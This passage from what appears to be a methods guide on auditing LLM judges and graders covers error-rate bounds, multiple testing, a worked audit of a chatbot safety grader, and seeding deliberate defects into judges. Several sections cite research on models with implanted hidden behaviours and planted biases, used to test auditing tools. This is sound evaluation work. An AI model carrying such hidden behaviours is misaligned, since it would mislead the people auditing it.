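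When a judge has been tested on only some of an agent's runs, an auditor can report a range for the success rate, limit the claim to the tested runs, or have people label the rest. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example in which the judge is untested on 20% of runs. Successes in the tested part make up 44.5% of all runs. The untested runs could all be failures or all be successes, so the true success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. Applying the judge's error rates from short runs to all runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

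### How many trials a limit requires

If a judge makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 102 trials, this gives 2.9%. A bound of 1% takes 299 trials, and each error the auditor finds raises the number.

| Errors found | Trials for a 5% bound | Trials for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
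| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A plan that allows no errors will reject many good judges. With 299 trials, a judge with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The auditor should estimate how good the judge is, then choose a sample large enough to allow some errors, so that such a judge is likely to pass.

A small test can pass a judge that falls short of the required agreement rate. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests whether a conversation keeps its facts when a service switches between model providers, required its judge to match at least 18 of 20 hand labels (90%). The judge matched 19. But a judge that agrees with people only 80% of the time would pass such a test 21% of the time, and a score of 19 out of 20 rules out only agreement rates below about 78%. The researchers also chose the examples to cover difficult cases, so the result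 doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary outputs.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends estimating how many human labels are needed before collecting any. The estimate depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If the squared correlation is 0.2, even unlimited verdicts make 100 human labels only as informative as about 125. Below 0.2, the paper advises using the human labels alone or improving the judge and testing it again on other data. This rule would reject the judges for most of Jiapeng Li's comparisons of coding agents, where the median correlation is 0.21, or about 0.04 when squared.

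*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) suggests collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly, but the gain may be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, choosing outputs uniformly at random gave a variance only 7.7% higher than that of the ideal allocation. With 20,000 agent runs, learning the allocation from a pilot sample gave almost no improvement. Uniform random sampling is therefore a sensible default, with extra labels for any subset that needs its own result.

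Auditing many subsets separately takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided agent runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. The groups that met this requirement covered 21% of the runs under evaluation with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. An auditor should choose in advance the few subsets that matter to the decision and give each enough labels.

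### Several tests at once

Suppose an auditor runs six independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and rejects a judge if any test raises an alarm. The chance of rejecting a sound judge is

$$1 - 0.95^6 = 0.265,$$

or about 26%. Setting each test's false-alarm rate to 5%/6, or 0.83%, keeps the total below 5%, but it also makes each test less likely to detect a real defect.

Extra tests don't help with a defect that they can't detect. If only one of the six tests can detect a defect and its power is 60%, the audit has a 60% chance of detecting it. False alarms from the other five tests would raise the chance of rejecting the judge to 69%, but those alarms would lead the auditor to look for the wrong fault.

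Suppose an audit approves a judge only if it passes every test, and each test passes at most 5% of judges that have the defect it tests for. Adding tests can't raise the chance of approving a judge with any one of those defects, so the auditor doesn't need to make each test stricter. But adding tests makes the audit more likely to reject a good judge. If a good judge has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all. To have a 90% chance of passing all six, it needs a 98.3% chance of passing each one.

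Trying many judges raises the risk of approving a bad one. If an evaluator tests 20 judges with the same defect, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The evaluator should retest the chosen judge on new items.

Looking at the results repeatedly has a similar effect. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every agent run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated looks, which uses the same kind of bets as Yitao Li's drift monitor, did so in 99.5%, but its final interval was wider on average.

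Related tasks can also make an audit's results look more certain than they are. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

### Passed, failed or undecided

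An audit that compares an error rate with a limit has three possible results. The judge passes if the upper bound on the error rate is below the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

For Usami and colleagues' test with 102 identical pairs and a 5% limit, the results divide as follows, with each bound at 95% confidence:

- With 0 or 1 errors, the true rate is below 5%.
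- With 2 to 9 errors, it could be on either side of 5%.
- With 10 or more errors, it is above 5%.

gpt-oss-120b made two errors, which puts it in the undecided range. A judge with a true error rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass this test only 39% of the time. Failing to certify a judge is therefore weak evidence of a defect, especially in a small test. The team still shouldn't use the judge for work that requires certification, but it should collect more data before trying to repair the judge.

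Usami and colleagues also use a "hold" outcome for tests that can't produce a valid result. They hold a configuration if more than 1% of its responses are unreadable, if a response is missing or belongs to the wrong item, or if they can't match the answers across the two orders. They held Devstral Small 2, the judge that wrapped its verdicts in code-block markers, and published no error rates for it.

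### Published protocols and official guidance

Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol with five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
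5. If repeat reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that the order effect is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol takes little effort because public benchmarks supply the labels. It would have detected that Qwen 3 8B, though stable, favoured one slot. However, it includes no input checks, planted errors or labels on the evaluation's own outputs. Its limit of 0.10 for the order effect is also generous, because a judge that must name a winner can reach it only if at least 20% of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped.

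Norman and colleagues also recommend giving length preference less attention. For all 21 judges, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 on MT-Bench. That is surprisingly low, because people's votes on MT-Bench partly follow surface form and the judges mostly agreed with those votes. Norman and colleagues used only one rubric and warn against generalising. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, longer answers ranked much higher, so the padding test is still worth running.

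Some protocols use disagreement between judges to decide when people should step in. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) runs two judges from different companies. If they disagree on more than 25% of outputs, people review every disputed case before the researchers release the results. The researchers set the 25% limit in advance, so they can't choose it to suit the results. But 24% disagreement triggers no review, even though one of the judges must then be wrong on at least 12% of outputs, assuming each output has one right verdict. The review also misses cases where both judges give the same wrong verdict.

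Ameur and colleagues' protocol relies instead on human labels for random samples. The evaluator fixes the set of tasks, labels a pilot sample drawn at random with known probabilities, and checks whether the judge's verdicts carry any information about success. A second random sample then supplies the main estimate. If there is no budget for new labels and the existing ones don't cover the new agents, the evaluator reports a range for each agent and ranks one above another only if their ranges don't overlap. In simulations with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts.

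Official guidance consistently calls for human labels but gives few numbers. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers setting objectives, running evaluations and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, built on the guide in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

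The Network tells evaluators to state their objective first and to validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, prediction-powered inference and a power analysis. It sets no pass mark for a judge and no minimum number of labels, and it does not cover tests of a model's safeguards.

The Network's advice on splitting data needs adapting for a judge audit. For tuning a tested model's prompts and settings, it suggests using 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. With 300 human labels, a 20% share would leave 60 for testing the judge, which is enough to bound its error rate at 5% only if it makes no errors. An auditor should first reserve the labels needed for the test, then tune on the rest.

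### One regression for several biases

Separate tests give separate estimates, and one bias can distort the estimate of another. For example, a judge may seem to favour a system when it really favours long answers. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate such effects together in one regression. For pass-or-fail verdicts, their terms combine into

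$$\ln\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{grader, system}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \gamma_{\text{grader}} \times \text{length}.$$

The grader term measures how lenient each human or LLM grader is, and the system and item terms allow for better systems and easier questions. The combined grader and system term shows whether a grader favours a particular system. Each grader has its own slope *γ* for length, and a steeper slope for the LLM judge than for the human graders suggests a length bias.

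Suppose people pass 50% of the answers from each of two systems, X and Y, while the judge passes 60% of X's and 75% of Y's. The human odds of passing an answer are 1 for both systems, while the judge's odds are 1.5 for X and 3 for Y. The judge is more lenient than people on both systems, and its odds for Y are twice its odds for X. Leniency alone may leave the ranking correct, but the difference in leniency puts Y ahead of X when people rate them equally.

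The regression can also help explain low agreement. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha between people and LLM judges was below zero. When the researchers removed each grader's average leniency from the model's predictions, alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from a constant difference in strictness, which is easier to correct than random scoring.

A regression can't detect a defect if it has no term for it. Suppose people pass half of the answers on their merits and a judge passes half at random. The grader term would be zero, as it would for a perfect judge. A term for each combination of grader and question could reveal the problem, but estimating it requires several graded answers per question. Dubois and colleagues used 50 in their example. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but not how often it finds defects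 in real judges.

The usual default for a negligible difference may also be too generous. Dubois and colleagues mention a range of −0.18 to 0.18 for the grader coefficient. In their coding, this coefficient is half the difference between the judge and people, so a judge that passes 54.5% of answers when people pass 45.5% would still fall within the range. A team that can tolerate an error of only 4 percentage points needs a narrower range.

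NIST supports using similar statistical models for a different purpose, measuring the uncertainty in language models' performance. In its report AI 800-3, which tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, these statistical models often measured that uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### An audit of a safety grader

In this invented example, a company has a chatbot's replies to 5,000 risky requests. It will release the chatbot only if it can show, at 95% confidence, that at most 3% of the replies (150) are harmful. A grader reads each reply separately and flags or passes it. People will check every flagged reply, so a false alarm only takes up their time, but a missed harmful reply counts towards the 150. The company therefore sets a strict limit on misses and a loose one on false alarms.

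The team starts with a single detailed rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompting methods on four sets of expert-graded outputs, including one about harmful replies. The single rubric gave the largest and most consistent improvement over the baseline graders, while more elaborate methods often did worse. The researchers still advise checking a grader against domain experts before using it.

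| Step | Calls | Items labelled | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and parser check | 300 | 0 | 9 unreadable responses | Hold and repair |
| Same check after the repair | 300 | 0 | None unreadable | Continue |
| Three runs on 100 replies | 300 | 0 | 4 replies changed verdict | Continue |
| Planted edits | 480 | 480 | 27 of 60 harmful non-English replies missed | Restrict to English |
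| Grading of 4,800 English replies | 4,800 | 0 | 210 flags | People check them all |
| Labels on flags and non-English replies | 0 | 410 | 99 harmful replies | Continue |
| First sample of passed replies | 0 | 600 | 3 harmful replies | Undecided |
| Second sample of passed replies | 0 | 600 | 2 more harmful replies | Limit met |
| Three runs on 120 frozen replies | 360 | 0 | Baseline recorded | Monitor |

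The audit takes 6,540 calls and labels on 2,090 items. Two people label each item, and a third settles disagreements.

The team runs the first three checks on replies from an older chatbot, so that it doesn't tune the grader on the replies it will certify. The team accepts at most 1% unreadable responses from the grader, and the first check finds 3%. These responses were reaching the length limit before the verdict, so the team raises that limit and starts again. It then finds no unreadable responses among 300, which bounds the new rate at 1%. The grader never compares two replies, so the audit doesn't need an order-swap test.

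For the planted-edit test, the team adds harmful content to 240 safe replies, 60 of each of four kinds, and makes 240 harmless edits of similar length. To pass, the grader must catch at least 80% of each kind at 95% confidence, which allows six misses in 60. It misses at most two of each kind in English but 27 of the 60 non-English ones, so it fails on non-English replies. It also flags 8 of the 240 harmless edits, which is acceptable here. Because the chatbot gave only 200 non-English replies, people label those and the grader handles the other 4,800.

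The grader flags 210 English replies, including the few with unreadable verdicts, and people find 92 of them harmful. They also find 7 harmful replies among the 200 in other languages. That makes 99 harmful replies, so the release limit allows 51 more among the 4,590 replies that the grader passed.

The team planned in advance to check the results after labeling 600 of these passed replies at random and, if necessary, again after 1,200. It uses a 97.5% bound at each check, which keeps the total risk of a false certificate at or below 5%. The team finds 3 harmful replies in the first 600, so the upper bound on the rate is 1.45%. That means there could be as many as 67 harmful replies among those passed and 166 in total, or 3.3%. This is above the limit, but the best estimate, 2.4%, is below it, so the result is undecided and the team labels 600 more. With 5 harmful replies in 1,200, the bound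 falls to 0.97%. The total is then at most 144, or 2.9%, and the chatbot meets the limit.

The best estimate is that the grader missed 19 harmful English replies and caught 83%, but it may have missed 45 and caught only 67%, so the result doesn't show that it is very sensitive. The grader is still good enough for this decision because people checked every flag and a large sample of the passes, but it would not be good enough as a filter that had to block harmful replies on its own.

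The certificate also depends on the raters' accuracy. To check it, the team mixes some of the planted harmful replies into the raters' queue. Other experts have already confirmed that these replies are harmful. If the raters miss many of them, the team withholds the certificate until better-trained raters have relabelled the sample.

The team then freezes 120 labelled replies, with extra borderline ones, and has the grader score them again each month. If those scores shift, the team audits the grader again. The team needs new labels for each new version of the chatbot, and a paired audit to support any claim that it is safer than the old one.

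### What the audit report must contain

A reader should be able to recompute the result and see which decisions it supports. The report therefore needs:

- the decision, the largest acceptable error, and the date on which the team set each threshold;
- the judge's full configuration, including the provider and the version of the code, with the raw logs;
- the number of judges, prompts and cut-offs the team tried, and which data it used to choose among them;
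- the counts behind every rate, with intervals, for each system and each important subset;
- the number of missing, unreadable and tied verdicts, and how the team treated them;
- how the team sampled the labelled items, who labelled them, and how often the raters disagreed;
- every repair, and which tests the team ran again afterwards;
- the defects that no test covered, and the changes that would make the result out of date.

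An audit's conclusion should claim only what the evidence supports. The company in the example can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of the chatbot's replies to these 5,000 requests were harmful by its raters' standard. This result doesn't establish that the grader is 97% accurate, or that at most 3% of replies to other requests will be harmful.

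## Testing the audit itself

An audit can approve a defective judge or reject a sound one, so it has a detection rate for each kind of defect and a false-alarm rate on sound judges. Neither rate means much alone, because an audit that rejects every judge catches every defect. To measure both rates, a team builds judges with seeded (deliberately added) defects, mixes them with unaltered judges and runs the whole audit on all of them.

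### Building judges with known defects

The simplest way to seed a defect is with a wrapper, a small program that alters the judge's inputs or verdicts.

| Seeded defect | What the wrapper does | Test that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forced order effect | Picks whichever answer comes first, on a fixed share of pairs | Order swap |
| Length bonus | Adds a point each time the answer's length doubles | Padding |
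| Shifted threshold | Lowers the pass mark from 7 to 6 | Human labels |
| Dropped input field | Deletes the tool results before the judge reads the run | Input checks |
| None | Changes nothing | None |

If the other tests can't detect the defect, they should flag the altered judge no more often than the unaltered one. This comparison also checks claims such as "repeats can't detect a length preference".

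An audit's chance of catching a deliberately added defect depends on the defect's size. Suppose a sound judge changes 2% of its verdicts because of noise when the order of the answers is swapped, and the audit raises an alarm if at least 6 of 100 verdicts change. The audit will raise a false alarm 1.5% of the time. If an added order effect raises the share of changed verdicts to 5%, the audit will catch it 38% of the time. At 10%, it will catch it 94% of the time. The team should test defects of several sizes, including the smallest one that could affect its decision.

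A team can also seed defects through the prompt. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) gave judges of code 12 biases through small prompt edits, keeping the rubric, answers and settings the same. This takes little work, but the model may ignore the edit, so the team has to confirm that the defect is active. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a set of models that have implanted hidden behaviours, for comparing auditing tools. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model. An audit that caught only those 7 would seem to have a detection rate of 54%, even though it caught every model that passed the screening.

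A seeded defect can also be too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and asked an auditing agent to identify them. The agent succeeded more often with models that stated the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A judge whose prompt tells it to prefer long answers may likewise mention length in its explanations. Using a wrapper to alter the verdicts avoids this, but the verdicts may then contradict the explanations, so the auditor should not read the explanations during this test.

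The team also has to keep the list of seeded defects separate from the audit's findings. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes how software can import a list of planted errors into a table labelled as judge results. The program that computes accuracy then compares the list with itself.

### How many seeded judges it takes

A perfect result on a small sample is weak evidence of a low error rate. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested an automatic scorer of code-review findings on 12 invented claims and 12 real ones. The scorer rejected all the invented claims and none of the real ones, but Kwon puts the lower bound on the rejection rate for invented claims at only 75%. To show a rate of at least 95%, the scorer would have to reject 59 out of 59 invented claims.

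Running an audit three times on each of eight seeded judges gives evidence about eight judges, not 24. The same issue arose when Kwon compared several set-ups of an AI code reviewer on eight cases with planted bugs, running each case three times per set-up. One set-up found the bug in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating the runs as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.017, but they were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up, the three runs either all found the bug or all missed it. Treating each case as one observation raised the *p*-value to 0.0625.

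No published study appears to have tried a full set of judge tests on a full set of seeded defects. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* comes closest. It simulates judges with known biases and measures how often ordinary significance tests report differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement between numeric scores, these false positives were most common when the judge agreed "almost perfectly" with people. One likely reason is that even a small constant bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. A judge with this kind of bias could pass an audit that measures only agreement.

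The rest of the evidence comes from software checks and from models that look for planted errors.

### Checks that share a miss

Xia and colleagues tested the two programs that had failed to notice the missing tool calls. Their writers worked separately, but from one plan. Of 34 deliberate violations that reached both programs, the first program missed two and the second missed one. If the misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be

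$$34 \times \frac{2}{34} \times \frac{1}{34} = 0.06.$$

One occurred. A team that assumed independence would expect one violation in 578 to escape both programs, but one in 34 did.

The overlap would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so these numbers alone don't rule out coincidence. The code is stronger evidence of a common cause, because both programs checked that every tool call had a result and neither checked that every result had a call. Two tests of a judge can likewise miss the same defect if they follow one plan or use the same items or labels. It therefore helps if a second person works out the requirements from the evaluation's purpose without reading the first plan.

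An alarm also doesn't always identify the fault. The first program's error output identified the violated requirement in 23 of the 34 cases, and the second program's did in 30. In the other cases that raised an alarm, the programs crashed or reported a different failure.

Xia and colleagues then added three controls to the pipeline and tested it with 19 constructed faults. Stopping after any failed step caught 11 faults, checking the files again before use caught four more, and matching every tool result to a call caught another three. The last fault, a leftover script, did no harm because the pipeline never ran it.

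The score of 18 out of 19 depends on which faults the researchers included. The 19 do not include a fault from an earlier test, in which the researchers changed the line endings in a file before the pipeline copied it for the judge. That change went unnoticed, and the improved pipeline would still accept it. The researchers also knew the code when they wrote the faults.

### Auditors with different blind spots

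*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) planted five inconsistencies in a short set of prompt files. Models from four companies each searched the files three times.

| Model | Planted defects found per run | Other findings per run | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 0.67 | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 0.00 | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.67 | 1.33 | A data-format mismatch between files, in one run |
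| Grok 4.3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | An out-of-date reference, in all three runs |

The models differed in which defects they missed, and together they found all five. This is only weak support for using several auditors, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini each found all five alone. A team that doesn't know in advance which auditor is best may still benefit from using more than one.

Repeating an audit with the same model helps when the model misses a defect only some of the time, as Claude did. If a model catches a defect in two runs out of three, two independent runs will both miss it only 11% of the time. But another run of Grok would probably not have helped, because Grok missed the same defect every time.

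Calboreanu recommends continuing until two full audits in a row find nothing. In an audit of a real system, nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Stopping after the fourth round, which found only two, would have missed 14 of the 51 defects. Some of the later findings came from comparing more files at once, so a low count may mean only that the audit has reached the limit of what it can detect.

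### Alarms on sound judges

Most of the extra findings in Calboreanu's test were real inconsistencies that nobody had planted. An unaltered judge may also have natural defects, so an alarm on it isn't necessarily false. The team can measure how much more often the audit raises an alarm on a seeded judge than on the same judge unaltered. It can also audit a program that looks up the right verdict for items with known answers. This program has no defects, so any alarm on it is false.

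Measuring an audit's false-alarm rate takes as many trials as measuring its detection rate. Xia and colleagues' controls raised no alarm on either of the two fault-free cases, but two successes are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. A small mistake could have caused many false alarms. Simulated customers made 40 of the 311 tool calls, and a checker that looked for calls only in the agent's messages wrongly flagged the results of all 40 as unmatched.

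*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) used hidden tests to decide whether programs approved by a judge were correct. Gozel first tried the tests on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15. They missed a program that rearranged the list it received, because the only test for that behaviour used a list that was already in order. Tests can also demand something the task doesn't require.

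After the experiment, Gozel found that two of the tests checked for things the task descriptions didn't require. One was the test that had missed the sixteenth program, so the task had never prohibited that program's "bug". That test also passed every program, which raised average correctness on one task from 0.52 to 0.68 in the first run. An auditor can look for tests without a basis in the task by tracing each test to a stated requirement, and for tests that pass everything by confirming that at least one seeded judge fails each test.

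### Judges with more than one defect

Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, asked two models to find broken rules in records of AI agents' actions. In an early version of the test, some records broke two rules, and the models usually reported only one of them. The prompts had mentioned a single defect or a single altered record, so this result was not clear evidence of a weakness in the models. The answer key also listed only one of the two broken rules, so a correct report of the other counted as a false alarm.

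Xue then wrote prompts that allowed any number of findings and made three versions of each of 100 records, containing zero, one and two defects respectively. The table shows counts out of 100 records.

| Result | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defect: raised a false alarm | 98 | 45 |
| One defect: reported it | 92 | 78 |
| Two defects: still reported the first | 81 | 37 |
| Two defects: reported both | 78 | 23 |
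| Two defects: reported both and nothing else | 21 | 7 |

With the new prompts, DeepSeek usually reported both defects, while GLM usually didn't. But DeepSeek also raised an alarm on almost every clean record, so its detection rate alone is misleading. GLM's result shows that a detection rate measured with one defect may not hold when there are two. Xue tested only one kind of pair, so other combinations could be easier or harder to detect.

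Two defects in a judge can also hide each other. Suppose a judge chooses by position on 20 of 100 pairs, and a second defect makes it call a tie on three-quarters of all pairs. Swapping the answers would then change only about five verdicts. An audit with an alarm threshold of six would miss the order effect more often than not, although it would almost always catch that effect alone. A team should therefore plant two defects at once in some judges, since four kinds of defect give only six combinations to test.

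### Whether seeded defects predict real ones

As with planted errors, an audit that catches every seeded defect could still miss any share of the defects of kinds nobody thought to seed. *BiasScope* (2026) argues that existing studies of judge bias mostly confirm biases researchers already knew, so a list of seeds taken from those studies would have the same gaps.

Research on software testing gives some support for using seeded defects. Xue cites a 2014 study by René Just and colleagues, who found that catching artificial bugs was correlated with catching real ones in the programs they studied. This makes seeded defects a reasonable way to compare tests, but an audit that catches 90% of them may not catch 90% of real defects.

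There is less evidence on LLM judges. In the class-diagram study by Delcourt and colleagues, six judge set-ups can be ranked by how many planted defects they caught or by how they did in a human check. The two rankings agree on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of set-ups, and guessing would get seven or eight right. The human check measured whether the judges' complaints were right, not how many real defects they missed.

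Another check is whether a set of tests ranks real judges in the same order as human labels do. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) compared two sets of automatically generated tests on 11 judges that assess whether summaries are faithful to their sources. Their own tool, which designs tests for each judge's criterion, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human labels. Dev and colleagues' reliability tool, which uses a fixed list of tests, had a correlation of only 0.10. Dev and colleagues' tool also found no faults in the judges of professionalism and toxicity, while the newer tool found faults in both. Finding no faults can therefore mean that the tests don't suit the construct.

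The gap between the tools may be smaller than it looks. The newer tool had 165 usable test cases and the older one 55. With only 11 judges, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.7. Ludwick and Hsiao also counted a fault as detected if the judge failed any one case in a group of up to ten. If a sound judge failed 2% of cases by chance, a group of ten would produce a false alarm 18% of the time.

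Planted faults that match a check too closely make the check look better than it is. Ballı wrote a script to change a number in each of 50 sentences but made it skip 20 at random. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20 unchanged sentences, as it was certain to, because Ballı had planted exactly the fault it detects. Most of the bad items in the faulty Turkish test set were cut-off phrases rather than copies, so the same comparison would have missed them.

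Faults from real pipelines make better seeds because they are realistic, although they can't represent kinds of fault that nobody has discovered yet. A team can reintroduce its own old bugs or copy published ones, such as a parser that reads "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" or a limit that cuts answers off at 500 characters.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Someone who has seen the audit miss a seeded judge can lower the alarm threshold until the audit catches it. To prevent this, the team should write down the seeds, thresholds and expected results before the first run. Usami and colleagues did much of this in their 102-question test. They selected the questions by a fixed rule without seeing any verdicts, set both pass marks in advance and replaced no question afterwards.

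The record also needs a date that the team can't change. Xue published digital fingerprints of the plan, data and results, which show that the files match. Xue points out that the fingerprints don't prove the plan came first, because the author could have rewritten all the files. The team can solve this problem by depositing the plan with an outside service that records the date.

Registered predictions are useful partly because they can fail. Kwon registered four predictions about the scorer before testing it, and two were wrong. Registered rules can also fail, as when Gozel set a rule for choosing tasks that excluded all four tasks in the study. Gozel reported the results for all four anyway and described the rule as a design error. A trial run on data that won't count towards the result can reveal such an error before the team registers the rule.

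Auditors should not know which judges have defects. *AuditBench* describes an earlier exercise in which four teams examined a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Xia and colleagues plan a similar test of their input checks. An assessor who has not seen the checkers will write valid and faulty cases, then, without seeing the test results, classify how the pipeline handles them. The researchers will adapt their tests before they see the cases, then count detections and false alarms.

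If the team uses some seeded defects to improve the audit, it should keep others for the final measurement, including entire kinds of defect it has not used before. Tuning the audit on one length bonus and testing it on another shows little about whether the audit would catch a preference for bullet points.

### Repeating the test after a change

An audit needs to be repeated when the judge changes, and retested when its own items, thresholds or code change. Even a minor software update can change a judge's prompt. While Gozel was studying DeepEval, a package of ready-made judges, a new version changed three prompts, including one whose description of the direction of its scores was corrected. Gozel compared the files and found that the prompt used in the experiment had not changed.

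Much of this retesting needs no new calls to the model. If the team has saved the judge's scores and its verdicts in both orders, a wrapper can add a length bonus, move the pass mark or force an order effect in the saved data. A stub that records the inputs it receives can test whether the input checks detect a dropped field. The team needs new calls only to see how the judge responds to altered inputs or prompts.
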